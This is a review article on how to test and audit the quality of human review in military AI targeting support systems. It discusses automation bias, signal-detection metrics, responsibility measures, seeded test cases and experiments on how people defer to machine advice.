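# Continuous testing and auditing of human involvement in military AI decision-support systems

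## Decision-support systems and the call for continuing audits

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to give people analyses, predictions or recommendations for military decisions they formally make themselves. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance and war-gaming, and increasingly for targeting, which means choosing whom or what to attack and with which weapon. Targeting has drawn the most concern because a wrong output can kill civilians. An officer who approves an attack may have weighed the system's recommendation carefully or done little more than click, and the record is the same in either case. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), therefore called on developers and users to regularly test and audit the quality of what people contribute.

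Computer aids for military decisions date back to the 1970s, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues note in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Older programs apply rules that people wrote. For example, an operator enters an aircraft's fuel level and speed, and a formula calculates its range. The same inputs always give the same answer. In machine learning, developers train a model on a large body of data, and the model then rates how closely a new object resembles, say, the objects labelled "missile" in that data. Its output is probabilistic, and the user often cannot trace how the model produced it. Armed forces accept this because they collect more material than their analysts can look at. Project Maven, the best-known American programme, began in 2017 largely to help process drone video, which by 2019 amounted to more than 4 million hours.

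### One recommendation, from sensor to decision

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems by what they do. Descriptive systems collect, organise and present data. Predictive systems use patterns in past data to estimate what is likely to happen, or what someone is likely to be. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Many products do all three. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) illustrates the difference in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. A descriptive output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more advanced system reports 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and proposes using long-range artillery against it.

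Procedures differ between armed forces, but a headquarters might process information about that vehicle as follows. A drone films it beside a farm building, and a receiver picks up a radio signal from the same area. Software combines the video and the signal, labels the vehicle, attaches the confidence figure and adds an entry to a list of possible targets. An intelligence analyst opens the entry and must check the label by watching the original video, looking for a source that does not depend on the same sensor, and considering what else could have that shape under a tarpaulin.

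A legal adviser then considers whether the vehicle is a military objective at this moment, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether the planners have taken the precautions open to them, such as waiting until the farm is empty. A confidence figure cannot settle any of these questions. The commander weighs the identification, the legal advice and the aims of the mission, and can approve the strike, refuse it, postpone it or send the file back. In the ICRC's reading of the law of armed conflict, people must make the legal determinations themselves, and relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy that duty.

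Much of the thinking in this sequence happens before the commander sees anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. An audit of only the final approval would miss most of the points where a person could have caught an error.

It would also miss a change in the sequence itself. Holland Michel warns that one complex system can merge several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output. The user then receives the identification, the choice of weapon and the damage estimate together, and can only approve or reject them as a package. In effect, the user decides only whether to trust the system, and that decision gets harder with each step the software takes over, because there are more hidden assumptions to account for.

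### The line between decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two technologies across the four phases of a targeting cycle: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing means, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate in the execution phase. Decision-support systems are already used in target identification, execution and assessment, but Blanchard and Bruun judge that their use for setting goals is still more aspiration than practice.

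An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore argue that reducing the risk has to centre on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

Some equipment can be either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on which mode its crew selects. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Anyone who audits human review of such a system has to record which mode the crew was using and under what rules of engagement.

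### Why "in the loop" is not enough

Human involvement means what people see, check, change, approve or reject when making a decision. Policy debates more often describe a person's position relative to the decision "loop". Bode (2025) sets out the usual terms in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. A person "in the loop" must authorise the use of force. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that can fire by itself, and may have a short time to veto. "Off the loop" means no person takes part in or oversees the attack.

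These phrases describe a person's position in a process, but not what the reviewer had on the screen, how long the reviewer had to look, or whether anyone would have listened to a refusal. Operators of air-defence systems are in the loop, but they may have only seconds to authorise fire, which in Bode's view rules out critical assessment of the target. This situation is called nominal human control, in which a person formally decides but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people as possible targets, describe reviewers in much this position. Such reviewers are also likely to take the blame for decisions they had little influence over.

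Commentators disagree about how worrying this is. In an exchange recounted by Nadibaidze and colleagues, Brad Boyd accepts systems that help to identify targets when people can vet and correct the results, but considers it unsafe to let them nominate targets, especially when there is too little time to correct errors. John Tramazzo sees nothing inherently wrong with machine nomination, because staffs and commanders "will (and must) always vet and validate targets". Few would dispute that they must, but the claim that they always will is a prediction about tired people under pressure, which only evidence about their conduct can confirm.

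A definition of what the reviewer ought to have is available from the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices that researchers compiled with 49 stakeholders. It defines human agency as a capacity with three parts:

- to understand a system's functions and effects in the relevant context, and reasonably foresee them;
- to deliberate and decide on suitable action in time;
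- to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

The definition joins its parts with "and", so a person who lacks any one of them lacks agency. In the case of the vehicle by the farm, an analyst who does not know that the model was trained on desert imagery may be unable to foresee its errors among hedges and barns. A commander with eight seconds cannot deliberate. A legal adviser whose objection reaches the battery after it has fired has understood and deliberated, but too late to affect the strike. The definition is a workable frame for an audit because each part requires different evidence. However, it sets no thresholds and leaves much of the meaning of "reasonably" and "timely" for others to decide.

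Bode prefers to describe agency as distributed between people and machines. This means that a decision takes shape in their interaction, so studying the person or the program alone will not explain it. The term need not imply that software has intentions. For example, a system that ranks targets affects which ones an analyst looks at first and which ones nobody reaches before the shift ends, so the analyst still chooses, but from a narrower set.

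American and British military documents tend to assume a clearer division, in which machines do the tasks they are best at and people do the others. Drawing on older research in systems engineering, Bode objects that handing a task to a machine also creates new weaknesses, such as lapses of vigilance in the people who supervise it. She suggests that armed forces place their practices on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency and track which way they move. Her spectrum has no unit of measurement, so a force following this advice would first have to decide what to measure.

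Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and so miss its errors, is one reason to expect movement towards the machine. Researchers have documented it in aviation, health care and transport. Bode reports that it grows under high pressure and stress, which are normal in war, and the ICRC says people are more prone to it when the output fits what they expected. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may worsen this bias. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that their output can sound confident when it is wrong and can include invented justifications, which makes users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

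### Tests, audits and monitoring

Testing, monitoring and auditing yield different information, though people often use the words interchangeably. A test is a trial under stated conditions that produces data on how a system, or a person using it, behaves. For example, analysts might judge fifty vehicle identifications, ten of them wrong, while examiners count how many of the errors the analysts catch. Monitoring collects data on a system and its users while the system is in service, for instance by logging how many seconds each reviewer spends on a recommendation. An audit checks records, tests and working practice against stated criteria, and the auditors are ideally independent of the developer and the user. Inspectors from outside a unit might take a sample of last quarter's approved targets and check the files against the unit's own rule that a second source must confirm every identification.

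Proposals for military AI increasingly combine testing and auditing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which concerns American defence systems, calls for a written assurance plan covering development, fielding and operations. CSET recommends that units using decision-support systems be certified regularly, that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations for their role, and that a designated officer document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents.

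Such checks can be made at many points in a system's life. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), published by a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, divides that life into nine stages: the period before development; research and development; procurement; testing and evaluation; education, training and fitting the system to its users; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical employment; and review, reuse or retirement. The stages need not occur in order. The model is useful to auditors because it links human decisions to each stage. For example, a reviewer may perform poorly at the tactical stage because the procurement contract did not require access to the original video.

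### The 2024 recommendation

Nadibaidze and colleagues ask developers and users to carry out "rigorous testing and regular audits via robust communication channels". These checks would assess the quality of human involvement and agency, which sets the proposal apart from ordinary software testing. A model could meet its accuracy target in every trial even if the people assigned to review its output had stopped reading it.

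They argue that testing has to be continuous because decision-support systems will probably need constant maintenance and updates. They add that some technical weaknesses may have no solution, such as bias in the data or brittleness, the tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions. If so, a reviewer who can notice failures will still be needed, however much work is done before deployment. They also doubt that anyone could impose a general limit on the speed of targeting, though they want limits in populated areas. This makes audits more important, because where commanders will not slow the process down, someone has to find out whether people can still think at its pace.

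The proposal rests on a review of scholarship, press reports and official statements up to September 2024, supplemented by discussions at expert meetings. The authors acknowledge that without privileged access they could not identify the precise part a system played in a given use of force. They inferred a remedy from reported problems and did not test it. The documents that reach similar conclusions are not fully independent, because Bode co-wrote the review, led the AutoPractices project and co-chaired the IEEE research group. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected sources would be.

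The recommendation also gives little practical guidance. It names a quality to assess but no way to measure it. "Regular" could mean every month or every three years, and the text does not tie an audit to any event, such as a software update or a move to a new theatre of war. It assigns the work to developers and users, who have an interest in the result, and does not mention an outside auditor. It also attaches no consequence to failure, so a unit whose reviewers approved all of a system's wrong recommendations in an exercise could carry on as before. CSET's certification scheme comes closer to a consequence, because a unit can fail to get a certificate, but its recommendation of "regularly" is no more exact about timing.

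Military AI systems differ so much that it is hard to decide what a single audit can cover. Wood and colleagues object that debate about "military AI" treats these systems as one thing, when a criticism of one type often fails to apply to another. Facial recognition of the kind that Clearview AI sells can produce false matches and bias tied to how people look. Primer's software for transcribing and summarising intercepted speech may instead flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines many sources and answers questions in plain language, and its interface may encourage automation bias. Wood and colleagues regard systems that nominate targets as more fraught than those that process intelligence, because the former allow people to offload the decision about who might die.

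A good audit result for analysts who work with speech summaries is therefore no evidence about officers who approve names on a target list, even in the same headquarters. The audit has to specify the software, the task and the users. Wood and colleagues deliberately leave out the context of deployment, so the audit also has to specify the operating mode and the conditions, as the Patriot example shows.

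Drawing the boundary tightly also carries a risk, because it can exclude systems that influence the use of force. Wood and colleagues concede that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same mistake. Nadibaidze and colleagues point to a "cascading effect", in which the output of a system with no direct link to the use of force shapes later decisions about it. For example, a mistranslated phone call can affect someone's risk score. An audit of the people who approve targets would then also have to cover the translation software and its users, who may never see a target list.

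## What an audit of human involvement should measure

Once an audit has named the software, the task and the users, the auditors have to decide what would count as evidence that people are contributing anything. The easiest option is a checklist. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) drafted sample items from the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts purely military ones. An auditor using these items would check that the overseer has received adequate training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, and has a stop button. A headquarters could meet all three requirements even if its reviewers approved everything they saw.

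The alternative to a checklist is a trial in which overseers work with the system for a set period while examiners record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override correctly. Trials are expensive and need staff who can run experiments on people, and their results may not generalize well to a different unit or task. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a trial where the checklist leaves doubt. For software that nominates people or buildings for attack, the trial should probably come first, because a checklist cannot detect whether reviewers have stopped reading the nominations.

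### Turning agency into observations

Human agency, as defined earlier, consists of understanding, timely deliberation and action that can make a difference. Boardman and McNeish's paper *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which draws on four years of NATO research, divides a similar concept into six dimensions. Three concern understanding: whether the person understands the situation, understands the state of the system, and can predict how the system will behave. One concerns time. The other two concern effect: whether the person can choose among all the available courses of action, and can change what the system does, either live or by setting limits beforehand. Each dimension is a matter of degree, so an auditor needs to measure it rather than mark it as present or absent.

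Understanding is the hardest to observe, because people who can recite a system's limitations may not recognise when one applies. A prediction test measures it more directly. Examiners could show an analyst 40 inputs for which they already know the system's output and the correct answer, and ask the analyst to predict, before seeing either, whether the system got each one right. Half the inputs might come from conditions in which the system did badly in trials, such as vehicles under netting or footage taken at dusk. An analyst who expects trouble with those and not with the rest understands something useful about the system, while one who predicts success for all 40 has learned only that it usually works.

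Such a test requires someone to have measured where the system fails. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that without a baseline for a system's performance, nobody can judge whether operators rely on it to the right degree. Partly for that reason, they left human supervision out of their assessment of test methods.

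Deliberation leaves more traces. A log can record when a reviewer opened a file, which videos and reports they viewed, whether anyone called up an alternative such as a later hour or a smaller weapon, and when the decision came. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats similar data as evidence that human approval of an AI agent's actions is real. It lists the delay before approval, the share of proposals that reviewers edit or reject, and whether the screen displayed the consequences. If approvals are a formality, the agent in practice has more autonomy than its settings indicate. By the same reasoning, a system labeled as decision support operates much like an autonomous weapon if its reviewers approve by reflex.

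Review time is useful mainly for showing that a reviewer did not deliberate. A reviewer who closes a file after 40 seconds has not watched a three-minute video at normal speed, but one who keeps it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and tracking the length of the queue. If a careful check of one vehicle takes six minutes, an analyst can complete 80 in an eight-hour shift without a break. If the system delivers 240, the analyst has two minutes for each, and an auditor can record a failure of deliberation without examining any individual decision. Journalists have reported 20-second reviews from Gaza, which would fail this comparison for any task that takes longer.

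People under such a load also have to decide how to divide their attention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 41 student answers to each of two exercises. That left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. These findings come from four workshops about grading and cannot predict how officers behave, but they are a reason to ask reviewers which cases they skim.

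Faas and colleagues also cite a theory that an effective overseer must have not only knowledge and power but also command of their own faculties and the desire to do the job properly. The three-part definition of agency does not mention fatigue or motivation, so an audit should record hours on duty and ask what a reviewer stands to lose by saying no.

To measure whether human involvement affects outcomes, the auditor counts rejections and corrections, reads the recorded reasons, and checks what happened after each rejection, such as whether the target came off the list, someone obtained a second source, or the strike was moved to another hour. If a reviewer rejects 40 recommendations and the next shift approves 12 of them without any new information, only 28 of the rejections had a lasting effect. During an exercise, the auditor can also measure the time between an order to stop and the actual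 halt, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists as an indicator.

The way a unit collects reasons can distort the figures. If officers must write a paragraph to refuse a recommendation but only click to approve it, approving clears the queue faster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and says overriding should not harm an officer's career where managers track throughput. An auditor can check both by timing the two procedures and by comparing the appraisals of officers who refuse often with those of officers who rarely do.

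### Why the approval rate misleads

All these records help establish whether a person had the means to judge, but not whether they judged well. The approval rate is the easiest figure to obtain, but it is not enough to measure the quality of judgement. Richard and colleagues observe that approvals become more frequent both when a system gets more reliable and when approving becomes routine. They recommend measuring rejections and documenting the reasons, though a count of rejections can also mislead.

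Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 40. One reads the files and rejects 30 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones. The other picks 40 at random, which on average means rejecting 4 wrong ones and 36 right ones.

| | Reviewer who reads | Reviewer who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 100 | 30 | 4 |
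| Right recommendations rejected, of 900 | 10 | 36 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 4% |
| False rejection rate | 1.1% | 4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.8 | 0 |

The catch rate separates the two, but a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error, so an auditor also needs the false rejection rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and radar engineers use to study how well observers tell a signal from noise, combines both rates. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for effective human oversight, describes AI monitoring in these terms.

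In this setting, the "signal" is a wrong recommendation. Each file arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look convincing and some correct files look odd. The simplest version of the theory represents the levels of suspicion in each group as a bell curve, with both curves the same width. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer rejects any file that arouses more suspicion than their threshold.

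To estimate sensitivity, the auditor converts both rates into positions on a standard bell curve, called z-scores, and subtracts:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

For the reviewer who reads, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.011) is −2.29, so d′ is about 1.8. For the other reviewer, both rates are 4 per cent, so d′ is 0 and the rejections contain no information about which recommendations are wrong.

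Separating sensitivity from the threshold is useful because a commander can change the threshold with an order, whereas raising sensitivity takes better information, more time or more training. Suppose a commander tells the first reviewer to be more cautious, and the reviewer lowers the threshold until the catch rate reaches 70 per cent. If sensitivity stayed the same, the reviewer would also reject about 97 of the 900 right recommendations, and the approval rate would fall from 96 to about 83 per cent.

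Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways of doing so. A person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or combine with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The third requires leaving good recommendations alone as well as stopping bad ones, which is another reason the false rejections matter. In war, wrongly rejecting a warning of an incoming attack can also kill people.

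*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says more bluntly that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". That rule needs to specify a sample size. If 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a batch of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no errors, in which case approving all 50 is correct. If 10 per cent are wrong, that chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, and a reviewer who approves all 50 should have to explain why.

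### Measuring the person's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of what happens depends on the person at all. Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the toss of a two-headed coin has none. Let Y be the machine's output and X the person's decision, which the system then carries out. The person's share of responsibility is

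Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision before the machine's output is known, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the decision and the output together. The share is 0 if the output always determines the decision and 1 if the decision is independent of the output.

Suppose a machine labels 50 vehicles hostile and 50 harmless, and 10 labels in each group are wrong. One reviewer finds and reverses exactly those 20 errors. Another reverses 10 labels in each group, chosen at random. Both attack 40 of the vehicles labelled hostile and 10 of those labelled harmless, so half of all decisions are attacks and H(X) is 1 bit. Each reviewer follows the label 80 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of entropy once the label is known, so both score 0.72.

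The first reviewer has raised the number of correct decisions from 80 to 100. The second has, on average, corrected 4 errors and made 16 correct labels wrong, which lowers the number to 68. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every vehicle would get the maximum score of 1 and label about 50 correctly. The formula counts random disagreement as contribution because it doesn't include whether decisions are correct. Douer and Meyer present it as a measure of causal influence, and an audit that used it to measure judgement would reward random decisions.

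If a targeting log contains only the machine's positive recommendations, and nothing else about its output, Y never varies. Knowing Y then removes no uncertainty, so both reviewers in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations score 1, as would someone who approved 999 and rejected one. The calculation needs the cases that the machine did not recommend, or at least the machine's confidence figures. The calculation also assumes that person and machine behave consistently over the period, so auditors cannot pool data from before and after a major software update.

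An operator can score low without being negligent. In Douer and Meyer's simulated weapon system, a fully rational operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy, where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time, while the operators put their own accuracy at about 90 per cent. Given the costs, the best policy is to obey every alert, even a suspicious one, so the operator's share is zero. Yet when the researchers described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk, the managers they asked held the operator largely or fully responsible.

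The dairy result depends on how bad a mistake is. Cleaning a full tank costs about seven times as much as an unnecessary inspection. Under the paper's probabilities, an operator who suspects a false alert should start checking once a mistake is more than about 440 times as bad as the delay. Killing a family because of a wrong label could easily be more than 440 times as bad as waiting 15 minutes. Obeying the machine may therefore be indefensible in targeting, even if the machine is as accurate as the one in the dairy, where obeying it makes sense.

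People do not always follow the best policy either. In two laboratory experiments by Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, the model's predictions correlated strongly with the share people actually took. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better machine. They relied on it too little, and their share rose above the optimum. An auditor could mistake that for diligence. (The 2019 papers print H(X) where H(Y) belongs in the numerator of the expanded formula, which gives a different quantity. The 2018 version above is the correct one.)

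*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) partly answers the objection about random disagreement. The paper scores how reasonable a person's action was in a single past event, given what they knew. The score is 1 for the action with the highest expected value and falls towards 0 as the expected value of the chosen action drops further below that. A random refusal of a sound recommendation would therefore score badly. But someone must first assign numbers to the outcomes, including civilian deaths, and the score changes with the scale of those numbers. The measure may help an inquiry set out its assumptions, but it is a poor basis for ranking officers.

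### Seeded cases, second reviews and samples

Measuring the catch rate requires cases with known answers, which are rare in live operations. Examiners can add such cases to a reviewer's ordinary ones during an exercise. Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts stored pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that they were test images.

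The baggage-screening method of inserting fictitious threats transfers only in part to military systems. A screener who reports a projected gun delays a bag briefly, and everyone agrees on whether the image shows a gun. A fictitious target in a live queue could lead to a real strike. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* says testers should block false proposals before they can take effect. For weapons, it is safer to keep seeded cases in exercises and training, on equipment that cannot send orders to a firing unit.

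A reviewer who catches all 30 seeded errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 10 per cent. At that rate, the chance of catching all 30 would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. By the statistical rule of three, after no misses in n cases, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by n. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 cases without a miss. Ten reviewers with 30 cases each would supply 300 for the unit as a whole, but the average could hide one reviewer who misses far more than the rest.

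The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors resemble the real ones, but testers may invent mistakes that are easier to spot than the machine's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests a way to check this, originally for pairs of AI models. Testers measure how often a reviewer misses independently invented flaws, then how often the same reviewer misses flaws that the machine really produced. If the rates are 30 and 60 per cent, the ratio is 2, meaning the reviewer misses real flaws twice as often as the invented cases indicated. The paper reports no experiment, but a simple remedy is to build part of the test set from the system's own recorded errors and include matching cases without a flaw, so that reviewers get no credit for suspecting everything.

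When a reviewer misses a seeded error, the auditor should find out where the check failed. Gaube and colleagues give three conditions for monitoring: the relevant cue must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. If the interface never displayed the second image that would have exposed a decoy launcher, training the reviewer will not help. If the reviewer opened the image and overlooked the decoy, the cause may be workload. If the reviewer saw the decoy and mistook it for a real launcher, training might work. If the reviewer recognised the error and approved anyway, the auditor should check Gaube and colleagues' conditions for intervention, which are authority, skill, willingness, and an action that is feasible in the time left.

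Auditors can also run seeded cases through a whole chain of reviewers. If an analyst and a commander each catch 30 per cent of errors independently, together they catch 51 per cent. If the commander relies on the analyst, they still catch only 30 per cent. Gaube and colleagues found a related weakness when they applied their template for documenting oversight to an AI hiring system. Two people were formally in charge of oversight, so there was a risk that neither would feel responsible. The same problem could arise when an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all review a targeting file, and testing each of them alone would not expose it.

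Decisions already made in service have no known answer to check against, so the closest substitute is a blind second review, in which another qualified person sees the original video and reports but not the machine's label or the first reviewer's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements, which matters because most uncaught errors are among the approvals. Refusals need checking too. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 randomly chosen approvals would contain about 7 errors for the reviewer who reads and 10 for the one who picks at random, a difference that chance could easily produce.

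Adding a second review of each reviewer's 40 rejections reveals a difference between them, because 30 of the first reviewer's rejections were justified and only 4 of the other's. Scaling the sampled approvals up to all 960 gives estimated catch rates of about 31 and 4 per cent. The uncertainty ranges are wide, roughly 18 to 52 per cent and 2 to 8 per cent, but they do not overlap. The 280 second reviews, 140 per reviewer, are therefore enough to tell these two people apart, though not to distinguish a good reviewer from a slightly better one.

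Second reviewers can share the first reviewer's blind spots, especially if both trained on the same material and depend on the same sensor. Where later evidence exists, such as a report from the ground, it should override the second reviewers' verdict. An audit can also have analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommend. This shows how often people abandon a correct view because the machine's recommendation differs, which is the most direct form of automation bias. Recording these judgements takes time, so a busy headquarters might do it for one case in twenty.

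### When the right answer is disputed or the numbers mislead

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues raise this problem about fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. In military decisions, the same problem arises with proportionality. Two competent lawyers may disagree over whether the expected harm to civilians from destroying a bridge is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A catch rate for such cases would measure agreement with whoever wrote the test.

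Much of the file can still be scored. Examiners can check whether the building is a school, whether the damage estimate used the right weapon and whether anyone considered waiting until evening. To test the weighing itself, they can use pairs of files that differ in one important fact, such as 3 civilians in one and 30 in the other. Lawyers may disagree about each file, but a reviewer who gives the same decision and the same reasons for both has probably not weighed the difference. Examiners can also include cases so extreme that every lawyer on a panel, working separately, would refuse them. Less clear-cut cases remain unscored. For these, the auditor can report how much qualified people disagree, but should not count the disagreement against any of them.

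People who know that examiners are watching may take more care than usual. An announced exercise therefore measures what reviewers can do, and logs of their routine work show whether they usually work that way. If reviewers spend four minutes per file and open three sources in the exercise, but spend 50 seconds and open one source in service, their catch rate in the exercise is not a measure of their catch rate in service. Reviewers should know that exercises may contain seeded cases, but not which cases they are. Keeping the routine logs running all year also makes being observed less unusual.

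Any of these figures can become less reliable once careers depend on it. A minimum rejection rate would encourage the random refusals in the worked example, and a minimum review time would teach people to leave files open. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and asks auditors to combine such metrics with qualitative review of cases. Pairing the catch rate with false rejections keeps people from improving their results by refusing more files at random, because that raises both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that testers should keep the test set secret and rotate it, since people who learn it can prepare for it. A determined unit could still game its audit, but reading 20 complete files with the officer who decided them would make empty reasons hard to hide.

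A recommendation can also be technically correct but inappropriate in its context of use, as the AutoPractices Project warns. The vehicle by the farm may really be an enemy tank, as labelled, while its crew is climbing out with a white flag. If examiners define an error as a false label, they will not count a reviewer's approval of this strike as a mistake. The definition of a wrong recommendation therefore has to refer to the proposed action, and the test set needs cases in which every label is true but the strike is unlawful or contrary to the commander's aims. Auditors should report the catch rate for these cases separately, because a reviewer who is excellent at spotting decoys might still overlook a surrender.

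## What experiments show about people who receive machine advice

Researchers have run trials that resemble seeded exercises, mostly with civilians doing simple tasks. They test for automation bias and also for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a reviewer may dismiss a correct warning that the building next to a target is a clinic, and an auditor who looked only for automation bias would miss this error.

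### Two earlier experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

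People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They suggest that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts come closest to trusting it the right amount.

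The curve is weak evidence about automation bias because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. Those who failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

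Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how much bad advice worsened people's decisions. They presented the task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, eight images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, but they did not know its responses were random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

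| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy could fall below 50 per cent because most first answers were right, so a robot disagreeing at random mostly contradicted right answers. The robot disagreed in only half the trials, and people almost always kept their answer when it agreed, so the loss over a whole session was about half the loss shown in the table. A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when a plain machine displayed its disagreement in a text box, and 67.9 per cent when an animated humanoid voiced it.

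However, participants who had forgotten the symbol could not look it up, and those who deferred to the machine had initially been less sure (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who did not (66). The experiments therefore show how people defer when they are unsure and have no other source of information. An analyst who can replay the video might defer less often. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and call for studies with people who have relevant expertise.

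### Cadets and serving personnel

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) partly answered that call by giving the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the answer themselves, their statistical model predicted that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The uncertainty ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, do not overlap.

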